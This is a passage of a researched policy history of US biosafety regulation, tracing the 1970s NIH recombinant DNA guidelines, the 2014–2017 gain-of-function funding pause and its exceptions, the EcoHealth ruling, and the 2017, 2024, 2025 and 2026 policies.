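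This argument depended on both the bacteria seeming safe and the research promising something useful. A few hormone genes would have been a weak reason to leave dangerous bacteria unregulated, and without the promised benefits, some unnecessary paperwork would have done the public little harm. The hormones also gave scientists an answer to a complaint they took seriously. In *Limiting science* (1978), a biologist conceded that basic biology had "yet to have a major impact" on preventing and treating disease, and that people were growing impatient.

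The House bill had already been stalled for several months when Genentech and City of Hope announced their human insulin result, so insulin can't explain why it stalled, though it may have discouraged a revival. The next major bill, in January 1980, would only have required people not covered by the NIH rules to notify the government of their work, and Congress took no action on it. According to the Office of Technology Assessment (1981), a presidential bioethics commission concluded that year that the government was already adequately overseeing the biological hazards.

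### How the NIH loosened its rules

The advisory committee began revising the guidelines in January 1977, before anyone had copied an insulin gene, and proposed revisions in September. Officials then held a public hearing, consulted experts on viruses and plant diseases, published another draft in July 1978 and held a second hearing. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the committee, suggests in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that an activist health secretary and the threat of legislation may have slowed the process. So the bills probably helped keep the old rules in force, even though none passed.

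The new rules took effect on January 2, 1979, and they included a procedure for further changes. Anyone could now propose one, and Talbot reports that the NIH revised the guidelines about every three months from then on. Johnson lists these main steps:

| Date of revision | What changed | Share of studies affected |
|---|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment in general, and exemptions for the least hazardous classes of experiment | No figure |
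| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for many K-12 experiments, and often only a local committee to notify | Part of the roughly 80% that used K-12 |
| November 1980 | Lower physical containment for other hosts, and fewer notification requirements | No figure |
| July 1981 | Exemption for K-12 and a few other hosts | About 80%, plus the studies using those hosts |
| April 1982 | A simpler version, with prior review for certain experiments | No figure |

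The 80% figure is the share of all studies that used K-12, so it measures exemptions only from July 1981 onward. In January 1980 the NIH eased the rules for many of those studies but still required researchers to follow them.

By 1981 some of the scientists who had called for caution wanted to loosen the rules further. David Baltimore, who had signed the Berg letter, and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The advisory committee considered several versions of this idea, but in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 for an alternative from Susan Gottesman, which kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The NIH adopted it in April. US regulators didn't approve bacterial insulin for patients until that October, so the approved drug can't have caused any of these changes, although people had expected it for years.

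### New safety evidence

The most important safety meeting took place in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. Experts there agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. They reached this agreement partly because the meeting consulted different people. Fredrickson describes the workshop as a synthesis of old and new information, and thought infection experts could have corrected the molecular biologists much earlier.

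The Falmouth meeting can explain why the NIH eased the rules for K-12, but it less easily explains the changes for other organisms, which is why officials held further meetings about viruses and plant pathogens. The Falmouth meeting also came just after UCSF had announced its work on the insulin gene, so both could have affected opinion.

The polyoma experiment was a more direct test. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, two NIH scientists, planned to put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in mice, into K-12 and see whether the bacteria could infect mice with it. An opponent sued to block the work, but a court refused in March 1978. The researchers published their main results in early 1979 and reported that bacteria carrying the viral DNA had not infected the mice. The first revision was in force by then, so the experiment does not explain why the NIH started to relax its rules, though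 it could have supported the exemptions of 1980 and 1981.

### Wright's account against Fredrickson's

The historian Wright (2016) argues in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* that the controversy in the United States and Britain ended through "the exertion of social interests" rather than because of safety evidence. These interests included those of governments, multinational corporations, genetic engineering firms and scientists. She developed the case in a 1994 book, arguing that much scientific uncertainty remained throughout the period, so the evidence alone could not have dictated any particular policy.

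Fredrickson presents the loosening of the rules as the correction of an overcautious start. He says scientists faced a real uncertainty, paused and wrote rules without enough expert advice, and then spent years getting permission to revise them as they learned more. He thought dissident scientists and environmental activists had exploited the issue. As the official responsible for the rules, he had an interest in making their revision look orderly and scientific, though many of the dates and documents in his account are public.

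Fredrickson and Wright disagree less about the failed bills than one might expect. Fredrickson reports that scientists appealed strongly to Congress and that legislators lost their enthusiasm during 1977 and 1978. This is close to what Wright means by the exertion of interests. Safety evidence probably made the appeals more persuasive, but it would not have reached Congress as effectively if scientists had not organized.

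They disagree more about the guidelines. Drug companies certainly took part. The industry's trade association and Lilly's vice president for research testified to the House in April 1977, and Fredrickson says officials met drug companies while finishing the 1978 revision. Commercial stakes then grew, especially after June 1980, when the Supreme Court ruled that companies could patent genetically engineered organisms. But we can tell from the meetings only that companies had access to officials, not what the officials changed as a result.

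The revisions mostly support Fredrickson's account. If medical or commercial promise had been the main reason for loosening the rules, one might expect the NIH to have exempted hormone genes first. Instead it sorted experiments largely by the organism that carried the DNA and by the estimated hazard. Even in the debates of 1981, the committee's proposals kept warnings against giving organisms new toxin genes or drug resistance. This evidence isn't decisive, though, because E. coli K-12 was also the main host for the hormone work, so an exemption based purely on safety would have given the insulin companies most of what they wanted.

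Wright's comparison with Britain raises a similar difficulty. Trade unions had seats on the British advisory committee, and she argues that their concern for laboratory workers helped keep British policy different from American policy between 1976 and 1978. After that, fears about international competition overcame the unions' reservations, and the two countries' policies converged. The convergence fits her explanation, but it also fits Fredrickson's, because British officials could read the same safety evidence as American ones. The early difference is better evidence for Wright, because it suggests that a committee's membership affects how much reassurance it demands, even when the science is the same.

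No experiment could prove that recombinant bacteria would never cause harm, so officials had to decide when they had enough evidence. Hormones probably affected the guidelines most through this decision, because people who expect insulin and new vaccines will usually accept a small remaining risk sooner than people who expect no benefit. The Falmouth consensus gave officials a reason to think the risk was small, and the expected medicines made it seem more worth taking.

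In 1982 the committee voted to keep the guidelines mandatory, even though commercial interest was much greater than in 1977 and prominent scientists wanted a voluntary code. This counts against the strongest version of Wright's argument. But some companies may have been content with mandatory guidelines. Genentech and Lilly had voluntarily submitted plans for large-scale production to the committee, and according to Walters, Fredrickson believed that the committee's reviews had helped prevent delays in moving from the laboratory to the factory.

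## How did the public-health exception work in the gain-of-function pause?

The exception mainly corrected a rule that was too broad. When the US government stopped funding some gain-of-function research in October 2014, the pause covered work that several of its supporters thought should continue. The NIH later made exceptions for 10 of 21 projects, including every study that aimed to reproduce Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) in mice. Controversial attempts to alter bird-flu viruses stayed on hold. Projects could escape the pause more easily through its wording than through the exception, because officials could rule that the pause didn't cover a project without having to decide that the work was urgent.

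### From bird flu to a federal pause

The dispute began in 2011, when two government-funded teams revealed that they had made the H5N1 bird-flu virus spread more easily between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The teams wanted to know whether the virus might evolve this ability in nature and start a pandemic, but critics feared that the laboratory strain would escape and start one.

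In January 2012 flu researchers voluntarily stopped gain-of-function experiments. The NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then issued new safety guidelines for dangerous bird-flu strains, and the Department of Health and Human Services wrote a framework for deciding which of the disputed experiments to fund. A working group of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on such research, describes both steps in *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016).

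The voluntary moratorium lasted about a year. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who led one of the two teams, thought the new rules were enough. "I do not know what else is needed," he wrote in an email quoted by the broadcaster GBH (2014), adding that scientists could never satisfy critics who demanded "zero risk". He was arguing about oversight and didn't mention the vaccines the work might produce.

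A series of safety failures at federal laboratories followed in 2014, including CDC accidents with anthrax and a deadly flu virus. Shea (2014) told Congress in *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* that officials had found undeclared pathogens in insecure laboratories and workers who might have been exposed without protection. None of the incidents involved gain-of-function experiments as such. But the White House thought they cast doubt on the safety assumptions behind its funding decisions, and those assumptions mattered most where an escape could start a pandemic.

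### What the pause covered

The U.S. Government (2014) announced the funding pause on October 17. Agencies would give no new money to projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them by the respiratory route. SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) had killed nearly 800 people about a decade earlier. Officials planned to review the risks and benefits and adopt a new policy in less than a year.

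This definition was broad. In a Q&A that November, the U.S. Government (2014) explained that "influenza" meant any flu virus, not only the highly dangerous strains. "Mammals" included mice, even if a change that made mice sicker posed no extra danger to people. But the pause did not cover computer models, work on isolated genes or anything else that produced no infectious virus.

During the pause, agencies ordered contractors to stop the affected work but asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. Those researchers could not continue for long, because NIH would provide no "new or continuation funding" for the work, according to its *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014). NIH staff could also help researchers redirect their projects toward experiments that the pause did not cover.

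There were three ways for a project to continue without being redirected:

| Way to continue | What officials had to find | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption for natural strains | The project only characterizes or tests naturally occurring viruses, and nobody expects the tests to make them more dangerous | Funding agency, in unclear cases |
| Ruling that the project falls outside the pause | The project does not meet the definition | Funding agency |
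| Case-by-case exception | The project meets the definition but is "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security" | Head of the funding agency, in writing |

The exception appeared only in a footnote to the policy, and it required research to be "urgently necessary". As worded, that standard was strict, because research can be valuable without being urgent or necessary. But officials did not define "urgently" or say how soon a benefit had to arrive. They also did not say whether applicants had to show that no safer experiment would do.

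The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the NIH, funded most of the affected research. A request for an exception there went from the program officer who managed the grant to an internal committee, then to the NIAID director's office and the NIH director, Francis Collins. The NIH also consulted the health department and notified the White House. Few officials could therefore grant an exception on their own, which protected the pause but worried researchers who wanted quick answers.

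### What researchers said the pause had stopped

The NSABB met five days after the announcement, and its *Meeting Minutes* (2014) include many complaints. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, who studied flu at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, said the pause covered research on how flu viruses escape vaccines. The NIH had also told her to stop projects that included surveillance of circulating viruses. Kawaoka had suspended work on a fast-growing H5N1 strain for vaccine production. He said it was slightly more harmful to mice than the natural virus, which could plausibly bring it under the definition. Bill Sheridan, the chief medical officer of the drug company BioCryst, warned that nobody could develop antiviral drugs under existing regulations if officials treated routine tests for drug resistance as gain-of-function research.

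The MERS researchers could cite a current outbreak. Kanta Subbarao, who worked at NIAID itself, said scientists had no reliable small animal for testing treatments. She had earlier helped develop a mouse model for SARS and wanted to do the same for MERS. Matthew Frieman of the University of Maryland called it "potentially the worst time" for a pause, because cases were rising again.

Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist and prominent critic of gain-of-function research, said that pausing surveillance was an overreach. Thomas Inglesby, another prominent critic, who directed a health security center at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, said that officials should narrow the definition of the paused research if it covered surveillance or antiviral development. Both still supported a pause on creating new viruses that could spread between people.

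They and others doubted that such viruses would help patients much. Peter Hale of the Foundation for Vaccine Research said that none of the vaccine manufacturers that answered his organization's poll saw any advantage in gain-of-function research for developing vaccines. Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher who had just left the NSABB, said no company had shown interest in making a vaccine against the strain from the ferret research. Schultz-Cherry replied that benefits can arrive unexpectedly. Earlier work on what makes some bird-flu viruses so dangerous had no particular medical goal, she said, but manufacturers later needed it to make vaccines safely.

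Lipsitch also objected that the defenders tended to compare gain-of-function research with doing nothing when they estimated what a pause would give up. He wanted officials to compare two sets of projects, one that included gain-of-function studies and one that put the same effort into alternatives such as better surveillance and a universal flu vaccine. This is the right comparison, because patients lose from a pause only the benefits that the alternatives can't provide, but it is hard to make in practice. Sheridan pointed out that the alternatives might fail too, because universal vaccines and new antivirals are both difficult to develop.

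The complaint about surveillance was the easiest to settle. According to NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014), by November 25 the NIH had written to all the researchers it had originally contacted, explaining that it did not mean to stop surveillance or routine study of natural strains. This only clarified the existing exemption, so nobody had to prove that surveillance was urgent. At its November 25 meeting, the board voted 20 to 1 for a statement asking the government to clarify the pause and speed up exceptions.

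### The exceptions of December 2014

MERS had by then infected more than 900 people and killed over a third of them. The researchers cited the outbreak and also argued that their experiments were safe. Ralph Baric, a coronavirus specialist at the University of North Carolina, said in a story carried by WFDD that adapting the virus to mice made it less able to infect human cells. He added that mice don't sneeze, so they don't spread these diseases through the air.

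An NIH spokesperson defended the broader rule, saying that a virus more harmful to one mammal might be more harmful to people. Stanford microbiologist David Relman agreed that the pause should include MERS and SARS. But he was most worried about experiments that would help those viruses spread easily between people, and Baric knew of no laboratory that was trying to do this.

In mid-December the coronavirus researchers defended their work at a meeting of the National Academy of Sciences. Inglesby accepted their safety argument and said it seemed "reasonable and prudent" to end the pause on coronavirus work. The next day Frieman and others learned that they could resume. KRCU Public Radio's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014) reports that the NIH had granted exceptions to all five studies that used a mouse model of MERS, along with two flu studies. The pause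 had lasted about two months for these projects.

Formally, the NIH could grant exceptions only for urgency, so it must have accepted that the MERS models were urgently necessary. The November minutes offer some support for this. In them, the NIAID official Dennis Dixon described the exceptions he knew of as related to public health, and gave animal models for developing treatments as an example. But the NIH released every MERS mouse study at once, which suggests it was judging a type of experiment rather than how urgently patients needed each project. The low risk probably made the claim of urgency easier to accept.

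The outbreak made the need for an animal model immediate, even though any resulting drug could be many years away. Sheridan had told the NSABB that the flu drug peramivir took 15 to 20 years to go from the laboratory to approval. A two-month delay is small by comparison. A pause of several years would have been a more serious delay, and in December 2014 nobody could be sure the government would keep to its one-year schedule.

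### From 18 letters to 21 projects

Shea reports that NIAID sent letters about the pause to at least 14 institutions, covering 18 grants or contracts. People often called these letters stop orders, and some researchers called them "cease-and-desist" letters. But the government said in November that the NIH had identified 18 projects that "might" include the relevant experiments and had asked the lead researchers to assess whether the pause applied. The NIH had earlier estimated about 20 projects.

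In December 2017 Collins gave the total as 21, of which 10 had received exceptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. He does not appear to have explained the three extra projects. The totals most likely differ because the first count was provisional. They may also measure different things, since one grant can include several projects and researchers could have proposed new ones after October 2014.

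The 10 exceptions all concerned flu or MERS, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* (2017). The NIH had announced five for MERS and two for flu by December 18, 2014. The other three could have been for flu or for MERS research that did not use mice. Stanley Perlman, a microbiologist at the University of Iowa, told BuzzFeed News (*The US Government Just Lifted A Ban On Making Deadly Viruses*) that he got an exception in January 2015. His was probably one of the five MERS exceptions already announced, since the NIH had said in December that official letters would follow.

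Almost half of the affected projects received exceptions, but the pause applied to very few projects. The 18 grants and contracts in the first count equaled less than 2% of the 1,008 grants that NIAID issued in the 2013 fiscal year.

### How the NIH ruled that EcoHealth's research fell outside the pause

Within weeks, agencies had started narrowing the pause by deciding that their own research fell outside its definition. At the November 2014 meeting, a CDC official said that an internal board had reviewed the CDC's projects, which concerned vaccines and antiviral resistance, and found that none fell under the pause. An official from the Department of Agriculture said that its bird-flu research was not covered because it used poultry and the pause applied only to effects in mammals. The Department of Agriculture's conclusion follows directly from the policy's text, but the CDC's is harder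 to assess because the agency was judging its own work.

The most disputed ruling came in 2016 and concerned EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit with an NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes the decision using NIH emails that the group obtained through a lawsuit. EcoHealth reported in May 2016 that its Chinese partners had already made two hybrid viruses from bat coronaviruses related to SARS. It proposed to test whether these hybrids could infect animal cells, human cells and mice carrying human genes, and to make hybrids of bat coronaviruses and the MERS virus.

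Two NIH staff members asked whether the pause applied. Peter Daszak, who ran EcoHealth, replied in June that the first group of viruses were only "SARS-like". He added that nobody had shown that the main bat virus could infect people, and that an earlier study suggested the hybrids would not be more harmful. He thought the MERS hybrids were unlikely to cause disease because they were so distantly related to the known deadly strain. He promised that if any hybrid proved more harmful, the researchers would stop immediately and tell the NIH.

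The program officer, Erik Stemmy, sent this reply to more than a dozen colleagues. Linda Lambert, who headed NIAID's respiratory diseases branch, answered that the SARS-like viruses were "technically not covered by the pause". She thought that the MERS experiments had more potential to be gain-of-function research, but that Daszak had the right stopping rules. Several others wrote that they had no concerns. On July 7 the NIH told EcoHealth that the pause did not apply, on condition that it stop and report if a hybrid showed a tenfold increase in growth.

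Daszak and Anthony Fauci, who directed NIAID at the time, later told Congress that the experiments did not meet the definition. But Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called Lambert's reading a "deliberate misrepresentation" of the policy and said the work clearly violated the pause. U.S. Right to Know points out that Daszak's letter cited a recent study without mentioning its conclusion that this group of bat viruses could directly infect people.

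The NIH could plausibly argue from the policy's wording that the pause did not cover SARS-like viruses, because the policy covered "SARS viruses" without explaining whether this included close relatives in bats. But officials imposed the pause because they feared that a laboratory might create a more dangerous respiratory virus. That fear applied to the relatives too, so a cautious official could have decided that the pause covered them.

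The case for allowing the MERS hybrids was weaker, since the policy named MERS. The NIH relied on Daszak's prediction that the hybrids would be harmless and on his promise to stop if they weren't. But the policy applied to what researchers could reasonably expect before they began, which the promise did not address. The promise would also take effect only after a laboratory had made a more dangerous virus.

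EcoHealth later reported that one SARS-like hybrid was far more infectious than the original bat virus in mice with human genes, and at times exceeded the NIH's limit. The prediction was therefore wrong for at least one hybrid, though it may still have been reasonable in 2016. In 2024 the health department suspended EcoHealth's funding, partly because it had not immediately stopped the work and reported the result. The viruses in these experiments were too genetically different from the virus that caused the COVID-19 pandemic to have given rise to it.

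In the emails that U.S. Right to Know describes, NIH staff discussed which viruses the pause covered, how the hybrids might behave and who would supervise the laboratory. A promise of cures had little to do with their decision that the pause did not apply. Because of that decision, EcoHealth never had to persuade the NIH director that the work was urgently necessary. That would have been difficult, since the project studied viruses that might emerge someday, whereas the MERS researchers were responding to a disease already killing people.

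### Whether the exceptions hollowed out the pause

Many of the experiments that provoked the pause did not resume while it was in effect, which suggests that it still restricted research despite the exceptions. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, whose laboratory had done the other ferret study, received stop-work orders in October 2014. He did not apply for an exception but asked the government to define the experiments of concern more clearly. Kawaoka said in December 2017 that his team would now propose experiments that it could not do during the pause, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies* reported that officials still had not decided at that point what to do with a handful of flu and MERS studies.

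The pause did more than delay some projects. Collins said that the 11 studies without exceptions were "probably obsolete" and that researchers who wanted to resume them would likely have to apply again. His comments partly support the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, who warned the NSABB in October 2014 that research is not like a factory that can shut down and reopen.

However, Collins also described the policy that replaced the pause as "just a way of regularizing the process", because the NIH had continued to assess and fund some gain-of-function experiments during the pause. By his account, the pause had worked partly as case-by-case review. But a review that turns down the most controversial work is still a real restriction. The flu exceptions are harder to judge than the MERS ones, since it is unclear what the excepted flu studies involved or why the NIH considered them urgent.

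The exceptions may have helped the pause last. Officials had planned for less than a year, and it went on for more than three. The MERS researchers had the most persuasive medical case against the pause, because they could point to patients who were already dying. The NIH exempted their mouse studies within two months, which gave them less reason to demand an end to the whole pause. When the government suspended funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research in 2025, the NIH refused to accept requests for exceptions. A researcher with a similarly urgent project would therefore have had to challenge the definition of dangerous research or the suspension as a whole.

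## What ended the gain-of-function pause, and what has happened since?

The pause ended in December 2017 because the health department had adopted the review policy that officials promised in 2014. The promise of medical benefits probably helped persuade the government's advisers to recommend reviewing the riskiest experiments instead of banning them, but it did not determine when the pause ended. The medical argument has been less successful since Covid-19. The government tightened its rules in 2024, suspended 40 projects in 2025, and in July 2026 banned federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research.

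### The review that the pause was waiting for

The NIH commissioned two studies to help the NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisory board, recommend a policy. Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, assessed the risks and benefits. Michael Selgelid, a professor at Monash University, reviewed the ethical literature and proposed a way to make funding decisions. The National Academies also held two public meetings, the first on scientific and technical questions in December 2014 and the second on the board's draft recommendations (National Academies, *Gain-of-function research summary of the second symposium, March 10-11, 2016*). Wolinetz (2020), in *Dual Use and Gain-of-Function Research Oversight Policy*, counted eight public meetings and about 100 invited speakers in the whole process.

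Outsiders had less chance to check the main study than these numbers suggest. Gryphon's report was about a thousand pages long, and Klotz (2015) complained in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* of having less than a month to comment on it. Klotz, a fellow at an arms-control group, therefore analyzed only the chapter on accidents.

### What the assessment found about risks

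*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) summarized the study's results for the board. Casagrande had led the study, which compared modified viruses with natural strains. His team estimated accident risk by multiplying the probability that an infection occurs outside containment, the probability that the outbreak then escapes local control, and the harm a global outbreak would do.

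The chance of a laboratory infection varied a lot between viruses. With seasonal flu set at 1, the team put the chance at 0.10 for pandemic flu strains, 0.03 for SARS and 0.01 for MERS. Laboratories handle those viruses under stricter containment than seasonal flu. The figure for bird flu was 0.43, but most of those infections would be in wild birds. Even with the most contagious flu viruses, only a small minority of accidents would start a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics.

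The team found that a flu virus that spread as easily as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people it infected would pose more risk of a global pandemic than any natural strain yet identified. Every other combination of traits would pose less total risk than the natural 1918 flu virus. This is only mildly reassuring, since the 1918 pandemic killed tens of millions of people.

Casagrande acknowledged that he could not tell whether the strains from the 2011 bird-flu experiments were already dangerous or would need further changes, because nobody could estimate a virus's spread between people in a city from its spread between caged ferrets. He also reported that natural SARS and MERS strains had a minimal chance of causing a pandemic, and that SARS would need only a modest increase in transmissibility to become a serious threat. These findings look less reassuring now, because a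 relative of the SARS virus caused Covid-19 four years later.

Theft and sabotage worried the team about as much as accidents did. A thief who secretly infected a member of the public would be much more likely to start an outbreak than an infected laboratory worker, whom colleagues would monitor and isolate. One such attack every 50 to 200 years would match the risk from accidents.

### What it found about benefits

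Gryphon judged each kind of experiment against the alternatives. It interviewed the researchers who did the work, who had an interest in the answer, but it also contacted every author who had published an argument for or against. Casagrande's main conclusions were these:

| Change to the virus | Medical use | Could other methods replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flu viruses that grow faster | Making enough effective vaccine, and making it sooner in a pandemic | Not in the near term |
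| Viruses that resist drugs still in development | Developing new drugs and getting them approved | No |
| Coronaviruses that infect or sicken laboratory animals | Animal models that reproduce the human disease | No |
| Animal flu viruses that infect, harm or spread between mammals more easily | Judging which viruses might cause a pandemic, and choosing strains for vaccines made in advance | Partly, since other data contribute more |

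The experiments that started the controversy belong in the last row. Natural bird flu can't spread well enough between people to cause a pandemic, so making those viruses more transmissible was the only change that significantly raised the risk. The main benefit of these experiments was better surveillance, which depended more on other kinds of data. The assessment therefore gave the strongest medical support to research that most critics had never wanted to stop, and weaker support to the research they feared.

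### The dispute over benefits

Defenders of the bird-flu experiments argued that scientists had to study dangerous viruses before nature produced them. In a typical example from Scientific American, two samples of H5N1 each contain a different new mutation. Researchers could combine the mutations in a laboratory and learn whether the double mutant survives, how harmful it is and whether it might spread between people. Samuel Stanley, who chaired the NSABB, called nature "the ultimate bioterrorist" and said scientists had to stay a step ahead of it. Francis Collins, the NIH director, said such work helps develop "effective countermeasures" against rapidly evolving pathogens.

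Marc Lipsitch, who had already argued for comparing this research with safer alternatives, said it had done "almost nothing" to improve pandemic preparedness. In December 2017 he added a more specific objection, which CIDRAP reported. A gain-of-function experiment can show whether one particular strain could evolve to spread between ferrets, which no safe experiment can show with certainty. But he thought the answer was not very useful, "because every strain in nature is different".

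Defenders can reply that imperfect evidence is still useful when there is little else. Casagrande found that gain-of-function data were particularly helpful when a virus first emerged, before scientists knew much else about it. A government choosing which of several new bird-flu viruses to make a vaccine against might reasonably want to know that one was a few mutations away from spreading between mammals.

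The two sides were partly answering different questions. Making a virus with a certain mutation may be the only way to learn what the mutation does to that virus, but safer projects might save more lives in the next pandemic. Lipsitch's objection is much stronger for experiments on transmissibility, whose link to a vaccine or drug is indirect, than for animal models and tests of drug resistance, where Gryphon could name a step in developing a treatment that depended on the work.

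The assessment did not end the dispute. In 2014 critics called the Cambridge Working Group had asked for a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" before experiments that might create a pandemic virus went ahead. Gryphon attempted one, but in 2017 the Rutgers biologist Richard Ebright said he was still not persuaded that the benefits exceeded the harms.

### The board's recommendations and the 2017 framework

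The NSABB settled its recommendations on May 24, 2016. According to its *Meeting Summary* (2016), it concluded that the only gain-of-function research needing more oversight was the small subset likely to produce a virus both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. The board also said some studies should not go ahead because their benefits did not justify their risks. Its working group considered listing such studies, but chose principles that reviewers could apply to any proposal. It wanted the policy to change as evidence accumulated, and board members compared this approach to the recombinant DNA guidelines.

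The White House published guidance based on these recommendations in January 2017, and the health department adopted its own framework on December 19. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) sets out the definition in two steps:

- A *potential pandemic pathogen* is likely to be highly transmissible and capable of wide, uncontrollable spread among people. It is also likely to be highly virulent and to cause significant illness or death.
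- An *enhanced* one results from increasing a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence.

The framework applied to projects that researchers could reasonably expect to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. It was broader than the pause in that it wasn't limited to influenza, SARS and MERS. But the pathogen had to be likely both to spread widely among people and to make them seriously ill, whereas the pause had covered even changes that only made a virus more harmful to mice.

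NIH staff would identify these projects, and a panel at the health department would review them before the NIH could fund them. The panel had eight criteria. Among other things, the science had to be sound, the laboratory had to be able to work safely and respond to accidents, and there had to be no safer, equally effective way to answer the same question. The potential risks also had to be "justified" by comparison with the potential benefits.

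Critics saw weaknesses in the last two tests. Ebright pointed out that the framework did not explicitly require benefits to outweigh risks. Lipsitch thought researchers could always pass the test of alternatives by asking a narrow enough question, such as whether one strain could evolve in a certain way. He still called the framework "a small step forward" because it created a formal review. Tom Inglesby, another critic, wished the government had checked that the system worked before lifting the pause.

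Few projects went through the framework's review at first. Collins wrote in NIH (2019) that the panel had reviewed two proposals by March 2019, about fifteen months after the framework began. It found both acceptable, and the NIH added the panel's suggestions to the awards. The earlier pause had stopped 21 projects, so the new definition probably covered much less research, though researchers may also have proposed fewer experiments of this kind.

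### Why the pause ended when it did

Collins defended lifting the pause by pointing to countermeasures and public health. This explains why the NIH wanted to fund the research, but not why funding resumed in December 2017. No new outbreak or treatment prompted the decision. In its notice, the NIH attributed it to the adoption of the framework. Gerald Epstein, who coordinated the policy at the White House science office, had told the NSABB in May 2016 that a new policy would replace the pause. Under the White House guidance of January 2017, adopting a suitable review was likewise enough to lift it.

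The pause ended under Donald Trump, but the change of government does not explain the timing well either. The Obama administration had started the review and, in its last days, issued the guidance. The health department then took eleven months to adopt a framework that closely followed that guidance.

The medical argument had more influence on what replaced the pause. Gryphon's report treated the most worrying experiments as potentially both useful and dangerous, which made a review a natural response. If Gryphon had found that the work offered patients nothing, the board would have had little reason to recommend case-by-case funding. But scientists also wanted to protect basic research, and officials may have preferred a review simply because it spared them from listing forbidden experiments.

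### Covid-19 and the 2024 policy

People were unhappy with the framework before most of the effects of Covid-19 were felt. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) report that the NSABB held a public meeting in January 2020 to discuss reforms. Critics complained that the reviews were largely secret and did not cover research without government funding.

The pandemic made these arguments more urgent and, as Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes, more bitter. Some people suspected the virus came from a laboratory, while others thought the evidence pointed to wild or farmed animals. The question remains unresolved, but it affected policy anyway, because the pandemic had shown how much harm a virus could do if it escaped from a laboratory.

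The NSABB's *Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework for the Future of Science* (January 2023) concluded that the 2017 definitions were too narrow. The White House announced a broader policy in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the change to the pandemic and to concern about American-funded experiments on bat viruses in Wuhan. The new rules would send more studies to special review, though fewer than a proposal from the previous year would have.

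The Dispatch reports that the 2024 policy exempted work on medical countermeasures, such as testing antiviral drugs, from review. If so, supporters of that work had gained an exemption for a category of research that needed clarifications and individual exceptions ten years earlier. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but regretted that the public would not learn details of the risky projects.

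### The 2025 suspension

In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump told the NIH and other agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research and write a stricter policy. The NIH began terminating and suspending projects that June. Its definition, quoted in the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), covered research that enhanced the "pathogenicity" or increased the "transmissibility" of any disease-causing agent or toxin, even one that could not cause a pandemic.

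The agencies halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy that followed. Scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. They also objected that officials had stopped some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen.

The tuberculosis researchers had a serious medical case, since the disease kills more than a million people a year, but the NIH accepted no requests for exceptions in 2025. In 2014 it had made exceptions for the MERS mouse studies, when MERS had killed only a few hundred people. The size of the medical need mattered less than whether the rules allowed anyone to grant an exception.

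### The 2026 ban

The stricter policy appeared in July 2026. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research, which he said could endanger American lives and national security (Bhattacharya, 2026, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*).

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars agencies from funding research that meets two conditions. The first is that the research seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, which include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, changing which hosts it can infect, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The second is that the research could cause "significant negative societal consequences". If a project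 might meet both conditions, an independent board must check that it does not.

Several of these outcomes result from work that Gryphon had found medically irreplaceable. Researchers make viruses resist drugs when they test new antivirals, and they change which hosts a coronavirus can infect when they adapt it to mice. Such research can still receive funding, but only if officials decide that it could not cause serious harm to society.

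The policy allows for medical benefits in three places. It states that it does not prohibit developing essential medical products or countermeasures against biological weapons. Under a footnote to the definition, officials are to weigh a project's contribution to countermeasures against its possible harm. Agency heads can also request a faster review, within 30 days instead of about 90, for research that is needed to respond to a declared health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security.

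The faster review is weaker than the 2014 exception because it only speeds up the decision about whether a project falls outside the ban. A researcher with an urgent medical case would have to argue that the project doesn't meet the definition of banned research, and the footnote gives officials some room to agree. Under the 2026 policy, the medical argument is therefore used to narrow the definition instead of to obtain an exception, which may make it harder for the public to see what officials have permitted.

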